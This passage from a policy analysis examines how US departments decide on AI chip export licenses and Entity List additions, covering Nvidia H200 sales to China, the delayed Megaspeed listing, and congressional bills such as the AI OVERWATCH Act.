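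The fourth case is different because the five-day appeal period begins when the chair rules. If the chair never ruled, the departments had no decision to appeal, and their silence can't count as acceptance. An order from Kessler to skip the committee would violate the president's instructions, unless the president had approved the exception.

It is also possible that the case did go to the committee and Kessler told the chair how to rule. The 1995 order leaves the ruling to the chair and gives the under secretary no part in it, but it doesn't say that the chair, a Commerce employee, must be free from instructions. Such a ruling would be hard to reconcile with Mi-Yong Kim's description of the chair as a neutral judge. A department could still appeal it, and if none did, it would probably stand.

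Even a clear breach would be hard to correct. An exporter that gets a license has no reason to complain, and others generally cannot challenge the decision in court. That leaves Congress, or a secretary of defense or state willing to take the matter to the president.

BIS's statement that several agencies are consulted doesn't answer the charge, because Kessler could have consulted them and then overruled them.

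### Approved chips and shipped chips

The May summary listed all the approved licenses as "Approved, not shipped." In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few." According to AsiaOne, Reuters has since reported that several big Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s.

Nvidia's revenue followed the same pattern. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. On November 17, the company announced that sales of H200s and related chips in China had brought in $2.4 billion in the next quarter. At a guessed price of $25,000 per chip, that would be about 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number BIS had approved by May. Several companies with 10,000 chips each would account for much of that total.

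These figures are consistent. BIS approved the sales by the spring, almost no chips shipped until the summer, and then a modest share shipped before Nvidia stopped selling them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on the November earnings call that the company was no longer selling licensed H200-generation chips to China.

By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Stanciuc reported that H200s had been piling up in Hong Kong because the government was withholding permission to import them. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, gave CNBC the same explanation for the low sales. Much the same had happened with the H20 in 2025, when Nvidia obtained its licenses but sold very few chips because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them.

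Low sales are therefore no evidence that the American review was strict. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error," which may be true of Nvidia's accounts, but the licenses would have allowed roughly nine times as many chips if Beijing had wanted them. The departments should be judged by the number of chips approved.

### When Commerce does not carry out the president's decision

When the president wanted to allow H20 and H200 sales, his word settled the matter, but according to Caputo and Curi in *Scoop* (2026), it did not when he wanted to restrict sales.

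They reported that Trump had approved action three times in 2026 (in May, in August and on November 5) against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted each time. Their six high-level sources either heard the discussions or were briefed on them. At the November meeting, Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative favored acting, but Lutnick warned that it would start a trade war with China. The president said, "Let's get it done." Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick reportedly offered to develop some options and come back, but six days later Commerce had not acted.

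Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. The quoted sources were critical of Lutnick, and one official said Lutnick had earlier gone to see Trump privately to try to change his mind. If he succeeded, Commerce was following the president's latest wish, and the other officials mistook Trump's lack of a firm decision for disobedience.

BIS had a new rule in force 38 days after Trump announced the H200 sales, but more than five months passed without result after he first approved action on diversion. Commerce had to carry out both decisions, and its leaders favored only the H200 sales. The 1995 order's deadlines and appeals did not cover the action on diversion, because they apply to license applications and no company had applied for anything. Two of the three reviewing departments therefore had no way to make Commerce act, even if they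 agreed with the president in a meeting.

On November 16, BIS issued its interim rule on overseas data centers. According to Inquisitr, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, neither of which has a vote on export licenses, had ordered and written the rule. It was unusual for BIS to say this about its own regulation, and it seems to have wanted exporters to blame Treasury and the council for the rule.

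## How the same departments vote on blacklisting a company

Defense and State had votes on the End-User Review Committee even when there was no license application to contest. The committee decides which foreign companies go on Commerce's Entity List.

Listing a company creates a license requirement and sets the standard for judging every later application that involves the company, whereas a license decision settles only one sale. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Until November 2026, sellers could generally ship advanced AI chips to a Singaporean company without a license, so the reviewing departments would not have seen the sales. Since Megaspeed was listed, sellers have needed a license to send it anything subject to the EAR, even an ordinary office computer, and officials start from a presumption of denial.

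### The committee's rules

The committee's procedures, which are part of the EAR and are reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, give seats to Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate, the Treasury." They don't specify when Treasury's participation is appropriate or who decides. Commerce chairs the committee but, unlike the chair of the Operating Committee, can't decide a case alone.

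Any member can propose a listing by sending it to the chair, who circulates it to the others. The committee then has 30 days to vote, unless all members agree to postpone. A majority is enough to add a company.

Removing a company or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote at the first level, so a single department can block either one. No department has a formal veto like this over licenses. The veto is limited, though, because a department that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), then to the Export Administration Review Board and the president. ACEP and the Board don't have to be unanimous, even on removals and changes. Commerce could therefore block a new wording for SMIC's entry in 2021 only at the first level. If Defense had won over State and Energy, the three could have outvoted Commerce on appeal.

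If members at any level don't reach a majority by the deadline, the case moves up to the next level. In licensing, by Mi-Yong Kim's account, a tie at ACEP leaves the Operating Committee chair's ruling in place. A proposed listing has no earlier ruling, so the company stays off the list until somebody decides. A deadlock therefore helps the company and its suppliers while it lasts.

Under the rules, a disputed proposal should reach the president within 67 days of the chair circulating it. The committee has 30 days, and appeals can take another 37, the same as for licenses.

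But the procedures set no deadline for Commerce to circulate the proposal, which starts the 30 days, or to publish the result. A final decision counts as every member's clearance to publish, so no department needs to review it again, but BIS still has to draft the amendment to the list.

### Honor: a 2–2 split

Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020 to a group of Chinese buyers that included Honor's own dealers. Honor was not on the Entity List, so after the sale it could buy American chips and software that Huawei could not. In August 2021, a group of House Republicans led by Michael McCaul asked the Commerce Department to add Honor to the list, arguing that Huawei had used the sale to get around export controls.

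The Washington Post reported the following month that career officials had split evenly, with Defense and Energy in favor of listing Honor and Commerce and State opposed. The question then went up to political appointees, as the procedures require. Treasury had apparently not voted, since a fifth vote would have broken the tie.

No listing followed, and the government has not announced how the case ended. If the appointees and then the secretaries had also split 2–2, the decision should have gone to President Biden. One department may have changed its position, or Defense and Energy may have dropped the proposal. Anonymous officials described the split, so even the first vote is less certain than a published decision would be.

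Under the licensing rules, a chair who sided with Defense and Energy could have denied a sale to Honor, and the same 2–2 split would have left that denial in place.

### Megaspeed: from investigation to listing

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued on November 16. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

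White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce to act since the fall of 2025, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The article's sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was warned repeatedly at meetings of the departments' deputy heads and replied, "That's a decision for the secretary." In May 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received an intelligence memo that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen.

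EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that Megaspeed was still not on the list on November 10. That was five days after the last of Trump's three reported approvals of action. The company was already in the news by then. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of being a Chinese agent. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he added, as quoted in *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026).

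Commerce listed the company ten days later, on November 23 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The rule covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

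BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has said verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company. Singapore said in November that it had too little evidence to establish offenses by Megaspeed's former chief executive, though its prime minister later said investigations into the company were continuing.

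### Was there a majority?

The committee doesn't count votes the way Bessent's remark suggests, with four agencies wanting the listing and one stopping it. The US Trade Representative has no seat, and Treasury has one only "where appropriate." Curi and Caputo describe the committee as consulting Treasury, which may mean less than a vote. Energy, which Bessent did not mention, has a vote.

The table shows how the vote could have gone if Defense and State had voted to list Megaspeed and Commerce had voted against. Treasury has no vote on appeal because ACEP has the same four voting members as in license cases.

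| Does Treasury vote? | Energy's position | Committee vote | Vote at ACEP, if the case goes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | For | 4–1 to list | 3–1 to list |
| Yes | Against | 3–2 to list | 2–2, so the case goes to the Review Board |
| No | For | 3–1 to list | 3–1 to list |
| No | Against | 2–2, so the case goes to ACEP | 2–2, so the case goes to the Review Board |

Commerce could not have kept Megaspeed off the list in any of these cases just by voting no. The same four departments sit on the Board and ACEP, so another tie on the Board would have sent the case to Trump, who had reportedly already approved action. If the chair had circulated a proposal at the end of November 2025, the case would have reached him by early February 2026 even by the slowest route.

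### How the listing could have stalled

Commerce may never have circulated a proposal, in which case the 30 days never started and the other departments had no vote to appeal. That would fit both Bessent's comment about the pen and Kessler's reported view that the decision was the secretary's, although the procedures assign it to the committee. But no published account mentions a formal proposal by Defense, State or Treasury to list the company. They may have argued for a listing only in White House meetings.

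Commerce is less likely to have circulated a proposal and then postponed the vote. Every member would have had to agree to the delay, including the departments that wanted the listing. Otherwise the delay would have breached the deadline, and nobody has alleged that.

Another possibility is that the committee voted for the listing months earlier and Commerce did not publish the result. There is good evidence that this happened to other companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committee had approved listing more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a fuller account of the same Reuters report, attributes the committee's approval and Commerce's failure to act on it to two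 anonymous sources. When asked, BIS said only that it routinely uses many tools, including the Entity List. Neither account includes Megaspeed among the approved companies, so they show that Commerce can leave a listing unpublished, but not that it did so in this case.

There is no sign of a formal appeal either. Bessent and the other secretaries took the matter to Lutnick and then to Trump on November 5, reaching the last level of the appeal process without using the earlier ones.

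The evidence on whether the White House wanted the delay is mixed. Commerce added no company from any country to the list between October 2025 and November 2026. Philip Luck of CSIS, quoted by 齐 in June, said the gap was already the longest in more than a decade. A halt that long looks like a general policy rather than a disagreement about one company. One Reuters source said Kessler had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies so as not to worsen trade tensions. Curi and Caputo's sources gave the same motive for Lutnick's resistance on Megaspeed.

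Trump's three reported approvals suggest that he did not want to protect Megaspeed in particular. Caputo and Curi report that when the other secretaries pressed Lutnick on November 5, he muttered, "I need to check with the president." Their sources took this as stalling. Lutnick might also have said this if Trump had privately told him to wait, but nobody has reported such an instruction.

Commerce's leaders therefore most likely held back the listing because of trade relations with China, with at least some tolerance from the White House. The reports don't establish how they did it. BIS attributes the listing to a decision by the committee, but the published accounts don't give the vote's date or count. The date would settle much of this. A vote in 2025 would mean that Commerce had delayed acting on the result, while a first vote in November 2026 would mean that the proposal had stalled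 earlier or that nobody had made one before then.

### Commerce's account

Commerce has denied that Bessent confronted Lutnick. In the joint statement with Justice, Commerce presented the investigation as its own work under Lutnick, although the investigation began in 2024, under Biden. Commerce also pointed out that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations.

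The two departments' statement is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Commerce ignored Megaspeed. But it doesn't mention the Entity List, so it doesn't explain why the company is not listed.

Commerce could have had good reasons to wait to list Megaspeed. Investigators sometimes avoid public steps that would alert a suspect, but BIS agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. Nvidia's "no sell" decision also made a listing less urgent, but it bound only Nvidia, while a listing would have applied to every company that sells servers containing Nvidia chips. Commerce also did not have to wait for criminal charges, since it eventually listed Megaspeed based on risk alone.

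The statement also doesn't explain why Commerce gave up the lead in the investigation. The New York Times reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped it after Nvidia intervened. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated this charge in a letter to Lutnick and said the suspension had let Megaspeed keep acquiring advanced chips (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)). Her letter relied on press reports, so it doesn't confirm them. The Times also reported that Justice had asked Commerce for the case. Both reports could be true if Kessler stopped the work and prosecutors then asked to take it over.

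### The rule that Treasury wrote

A week before the listing, the other departments got a much broader restriction by a different route. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release dated November 15, BIS described its new rule on overseas data centers as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

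The End-User Review Committee can add companies to the list, but it can only recommend other changes to the EAR, so it could not have made this rule. BIS normally drafts such changes, but Treasury and the council drafted this one.

The rule covers chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule depends on who rents the computing power, so it could cover a data center in Malaysia with a large Chinese customer. It also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not advanced enough to need a license. BIS filed the rule on November 16 and put it into effect on November 19 without prior public comment. Companies with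 pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licenses, according to Johnson.

The new license requirement for five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, may give the reviewing departments more say over chip exports than the Megaspeed listing does, because they can now review applications to sell advanced chips to most buyers there, including companies that have not been listed. The rule already required a license to sell advanced chips to Megaspeed when the listing appeared. The listing extended that requirement to all other items subject to the EAR and added a presumption of denial.

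BIS's release is strong evidence that Treasury and the council drove the rule, but weaker evidence of who wrote which parts. The rule is 132 pages long and came out 11 days after Trump's reported decision of November 5, so someone had probably started drafting it earlier. Commerce still had to issue the rule, and the finding on the five countries is formally Lutnick's.

The episode suggests that Commerce's control of the drafting depends on the president's support. The National Security Council works for the president, and with his backing it could get Commerce to publish a text that others had written. Treasury probably could not have done this alone, given the months of waiting over Megaspeed.

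### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Banking Committee is examining the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China and has invited Jensen Huang to testify. Both parties have pressed Lutnick, and Republicans have asked why Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed sooner.

Lutnick first agreed to appear on December 10, according to a CBS report summarized in EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). The date then moved to December 17. The committee voted to subpoena him if he did not appear voluntarily that day, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Senate Panel Moves To Subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick* (2026). On December 3, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily at a public hearing on December 17 and had committed to answering the committee's questions.

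## Proposals to change who decides

Members of Congress have proposed changing who votes on disputed licenses, who writes the licensing rules, and whether Congress can block a sale. The table compares these proposals using a hypothetical case in which an American company applies to sell H200-class chips to a Chinese cloud company. Commerce wants to approve the sale and Defense wants to deny it. In one version of the case, State and Energy side with Commerce, and in the other they side with Defense. The table assumes that no department changes sides and that the losing departments appeal whenever they can.

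| Rule | State and Energy side with Commerce | State and Energy side with Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | The chair probably approves, and Defense loses its appeals 3–1 | The chair may approve, but ACEP then denies 3–1 |
| Majority vote at the Operating Committee | Approved 3–1 | Denied 3–1 at the first level |
| Veto for any one department | Denied | Denied |
| Licensing moved to Defense, other rules unchanged | Defense's chair may deny, but ACEP then approves 3–1 | Denied |
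| Review by Congress | Approved, unless Congress blocks the sale in time | The departments deny the license, so Congress has nothing to review |

### Majority voting at the Operating Committee

Representative McCormick's bill, H.R. 7962, would require the committee to vote on disputes about China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The chair would decide only if the vote produced no majority.

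The House passed an earlier version by voice vote in March 2024 (BillSponsor, *House Bill 6602*), but it did not become law. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new version 44–0 on April 22, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June, McCormick offered the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

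The bill would help Defense only when State and Energy agree with it. The three departments would then win without having to find an appointee to sign an appeal. This would address the complaint by House committee staff that appeals take too much work. Commerce would have to challenge the result, but its right to appeal to ACEP is unclear. A 2–2 split would still leave the decision to the chair.

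Deciding by majority vote would probably have a small direct effect. In fiscal years 2017 through 2019, the chair went against the majority in at most 60 of 1,042 cases, and a vote could have changed only those rulings. Some of them may have been denials that most departments opposed, so voting would not necessarily favor the stricter side. The indirect effect could be larger if, as Steve Coonen claims, Defense reviewers have stopped objecting because they expect to lose.

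Mi-Yong Kim defends the chair as a neutral judge in the Bass, Berry & Sims article. Her argument also counts against this bill, although she wrote before McCormick proposed it, because a voting member can follow a department's preferences. The argument is weaker where the rules are vague, since the chair then has to choose a policy too.

### A veto for any one department

In 2021 the House considered a defense bill and the EAGLE Act, a bill on US global leadership. Kim wrote that an amendment proposed at the time, which did not pass, would have let "the viewpoint of any one agency" dominate decisions about national security and foreign policy.

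Kim described the amendment's effect but not its wording. The most natural reading is that a single objection would have blocked a license, since two departments that disagree can't both dominate unless any disagreement automatically means denial. On that reading, Defense would win both versions of the test case.

Giving each department a veto would be a far bigger change than majority voting. From 2017 through 2019, the chair approved 255 applications without consensus. With a veto, a single department could have stopped any of them, except where the dispute was only about conditions.

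The best argument for a veto is Coonen's point that US officials often can't verify how a Chinese buyer uses American goods. A department that fears misuse will therefore rarely have the evidence to win a dispute, and a veto would let it block the license without that evidence.

But State and Energy would have the same veto. State could have used it to block the sale to the Chinese company listed over Xinjiang, even though Defense and Commerce both supported the sale. A department that can block a license alone has little reason to explain itself or accept conditions. Kim argued that exporters need consistent and predictable decisions, and under this rule the most cautious of the four departments would decide every case.

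### Moving licensing out of Commerce

A more drastic remedy would be to give licensing to another department. None of the 22 measures that the House committee approved in April would do this, although several would reduce Commerce's control.

If Defense took over and the appeal rules stayed the same, each department would still have one vote. But Defense would supply the chair, hold the files and issue the licenses, as Commerce does now. It would therefore win most 2–2 splits, and it could delay a sale that the other three departments wanted.

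The case for moving licensing out of Commerce rests on the complaint by Coonen and other former officials that the department is too close to exporters. Kim would reply that the process needs Commerce's knowledge of foreign competitors.

Another reason for doubt is that Coonen also blamed Defense's leaders for failing to fight, and moving licensing to Defense would not fix that. Defense would have to take on Commerce's heavy caseload and find experienced licensing officers, who are already scarce.

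### Taking control of rules and letters

Representative Baird's H.R. 8036 would leave licensing at Commerce but let the secretary of state, defense or energy propose an export control rule to the Export Administration Review Board. According to PolicyRisk's *Interagency Coordination in Export Controls Act of 2026*, the Board would have 30 days to act, one member could extend that by up to 30 days, and a simple majority would start the rulemaking.

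This bill could change the standard for the next case, though it would not decide the test case. If State and Energy sided with Defense, the three secretaries could outvote Commerce and start work on restoring the presumption of denial for H200-class chips. If they sided with Commerce, Defense's proposal would fail.

Baird's bill addresses Coonen's complaint that other departments could not get a rule changed without Commerce's agreement. Under the bill, Defense could have forced a vote on the "uniquely required" wording for SMIC in 2021. But Commerce would presumably still draft the new text, so it could be slow to finish a rule it had voted against. The committee approved the bill 25–19, the closest vote on any measure that day.

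Representative McCaul's H.R. 8284, approved 43–1, would require Commerce to put each "is informed" letter through "the same interagency process as any license," according to the text in The Lobby News' *H.R. 8284*. Commerce can now send these letters without consulting anyone. Under the bill, a letter would lapse after 60 days unless Commerce published it or a regulation based on it.

Defense, State and Energy would then have had a say before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, and before the government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Companies that receive no letter would also learn what Commerce had told their competitors. But reviews could delay restrictions. If the departments had taken their full 30 days to review the April letters about Hua Hong's factories, toolmakers could have kept shipping in the meantime.

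### Review by Congress: the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6875 in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales. Mast modeled the bill on the review of foreign arms sales that Congress has conducted since 1976 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, 2025).

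U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers data-center chips that meet any of these tests:

- a total processing performance of at least 4,800
- a performance of at least 2,400 and a performance density (performance relative to chip area) of at least 1.6
- a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, connections to other chips of at least 1,100, or a combined figure of at least 1,700

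The proposal also covers chips that the EAR already control as advanced, and close equivalents. The bandwidth test matters because Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the performance limits. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) says the proposal covers the H20 and anything at least as capable.

BIS would have to send each application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. The filing would list the buyer, quantity and license conditions. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not help the Chinese military or intelligence services, reduce the supply of chips to Americans, or erode the US lead in computing power.

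To block the sale, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within those 30 days. Both chambers would have special procedures to speed up the vote. The president could still veto the resolution, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If he used them all, Congress would have to pass the resolution by about day 18 to have time to override a veto.

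Arms sales show how hard it is for Congress to block an export that the president supports. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

### The argument over the president's hands

The committee approved an amended bill 42–2 in January 2026, with one member voting present. The amendment added a class of chips that BIS could not license for China. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* described this as a two-year ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

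David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had shared a post saying that the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, adding "Correct," according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Sacks's description is accurate. Trump could use H20 licenses in talks over rare-earth magnets because he could promise them on his own, and a promise that Congress might cancel is worth less in a negotiation.

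Mast replied that the bill built on Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. He thought Congress should know about sales that affect "the future of military warfare," as it does with weapons sales. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors tighter controls, supported the review on similar grounds and also argued that American buyers should not have to wait behind Chinese ones (FDD Action, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, preferred to ban H200 sales outright but accepted review as a way to delay them.

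Darrell Issa, a California Republican, objected that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted the congressional review to come at the start of the application process so that it would not hold up production. That would help exporters plan, but Congress would be judging a sale before the departments had settled the quantity or conditions.

Other opponents argued that the chips on offer were not the most advanced and that selling them kept China dependent on American technology. Both points support approving the sales, but neither is a reason to keep Congress from reviewing them.

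### What the June text added

Mast's version for the defense bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would ban sales of chips with a performance of 21,000 or more, the same limit BIS used in its January rule. The H200 falls below that limit. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the ban would start at 4,800 or lower, so Nvidia couldn't sell China a new chip designed to fall just under 21,000.

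BIS could relax these limits only after two years and with the agreement of a majority of the Operating Committee. Commerce would need the votes of two of the other three departments, so Defense and one other department could keep the ban in place. The present rules give them no comparable power over a license.

The June text also tightened the certification. BIS would have to state that the government "has no information indicating" that a buyer has supported the Chinese military, among other things. This requirement might stop more sales than the joint resolution would. For example, BIS would struggle to explain why Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list did not count as such information. But the text doesn't say who could challenge a doubtful certification.

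For applications that Congress receives between July 10 and September 7, the text extends BIS's notice from 30 days to 60, evidently because of the summer recess. It leaves the deadline for enacting a joint resolution at 30 days, however, so Congress would get more notice but might not get more time to block the sale.

### The December agreement

In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to a September report (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that the defense bill should protect American technology without harming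 the AI chip industry.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach OVERWATCH and two other export control bills to the defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

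According to Faisal, the agreed version would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. Nvidia seems to have changed its position. At a hearing on December 3, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier Banks bill, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" The company had less to lose because it had already stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China.

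A second bill, the MATCH Act, would also shift some authority. It would have the secretaries of Commerce and State review which Chinese factories make advanced chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Commerce now makes that judgment in its letters and has no duty to consult State. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track exported chips and wouldn't change who decides on licenses.

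### The competitive market review

Issa, Meeks and McCormick introduced H.R. 8285 in April 2026 to address a different kind of unfairness, in which government licensing decisions give one company a head start over a competitor. For example, if BIS let Nvidia sell to Tencent in March but left AMD's application for a similar chip pending until October, Nvidia would have the customer to itself for seven months.

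The *Protecting American Competition Act of 2026* would require BIS to consider whether a license would be the first for that item and buyer. If BIS issued the license, it "should attempt" to handle competitors' applications for similar sales to the same buyer in a timely manner. BIS would also report to Congress each year on companies that got a license first while others were waiting, and explain why.

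The committee approved the bill 44–0, perhaps because it would require so little of BIS. BIS would not have to delay any license or approve one that would harm national security, and the bill would not change either version of the test case. Exporters without personal access to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would benefit most.

Security officials have some reason to worry about this bill. Coonen complained that one approval for China leads to the next, and the bill would encourage BIS to process the second application faster. Defense would then have even more reason to oppose the first. But the annual report would show Congress when an early approval had led to others.

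### Making the government disclose licenses

ECRA lets a committee's chair or senior minority member demand "any information obtained at any time" under the EAR, including license files. The minority member can do this without a vote or subpoena.

Elizabeth Warren used this power on July 23, 2026, to demand records about a possible loophole for chip factories, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). A January 2025 rule requires factories such as Taiwan's TSMC to presume that the advanced chips they make need an export license, unless they have checked the customer. BIS adopted the rule after Huawei used a front company to order chips from TSMC. Warren argued that the rule depended on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing.

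ECRA bars a congressional committee from disclosing confidential license information unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House committee's release of the AI chip records in November shows that disclosure is possible despite this restriction.

A law that Trump signed on August 19, 2025, also requires BIS to report to Congress every year on license applications and on its checks of foreign buyers, according to Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law*. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already request all of this information. The reports cover companies on the Entity List and a Commerce list of military users, so they would miss sales to a company that appears only on the Pentagon's list.

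Exporters reasonably object to publication because an application can show competitors what a company plans to sell, to whom and in what quantity. Officials may also be less candid if they expect their advice to be published. Giving Congress confidential access avoids most of these problems, but the public then depends on members who may release only what suits them.

Disclosure could show Congress whether Defense had objected in the test case, if Congress obtained the departments' recommendations as well as the companies' applications, but it would not change the result. Commerce might resist handing over the recommendations because the law refers to information "obtained" under the EAR, which describes an application better than an internal recommendation.

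### When the president has already chosen

Most of these proposals would not have stopped the H20 or H200 sales, because the president can overrule the departments or replace the people who lead them. Majority voting would have made dissent easier, because civil servants at Defense, State and Energy could have voted against an H200 license without an appointee's signature. Commerce would then have had to take the case to political appointees to get the license approved. Trump would still have gotten the sales approved, though probably later and with a clearer record of who disagreed.

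If a single department could veto a license, State might have been able to stop the H200 sales in early 2026 instead of only delaying them. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio would have had to defy the president who appointed him. Moving licensing to the Defense Department has the same weakness, because the defense secretary also works for the president.

Review by Congress would have slowed the H20 sales. BIS began issuing H20 licenses on August 8, 2025, two days after Huang met Trump. If the June text of OVERWATCH had been in force and BIS had notified Congress on the day of that meeting, BIS could not have issued the licenses before October 5. To block the licenses altogether, Congress would probably have needed enough votes to override a veto.

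The bill would constrain the president most where it leaves no discretion. He could not approve a Blackwell sale while the ban lasted, and the June text does not let him waive it. That text would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips, including the H200, and require BIS to deny new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Commerce would write the strategy with Defense, Energy, State and the White House science office, so a president who wanted to resume H200 sales sooner could order them to finish it quickly.
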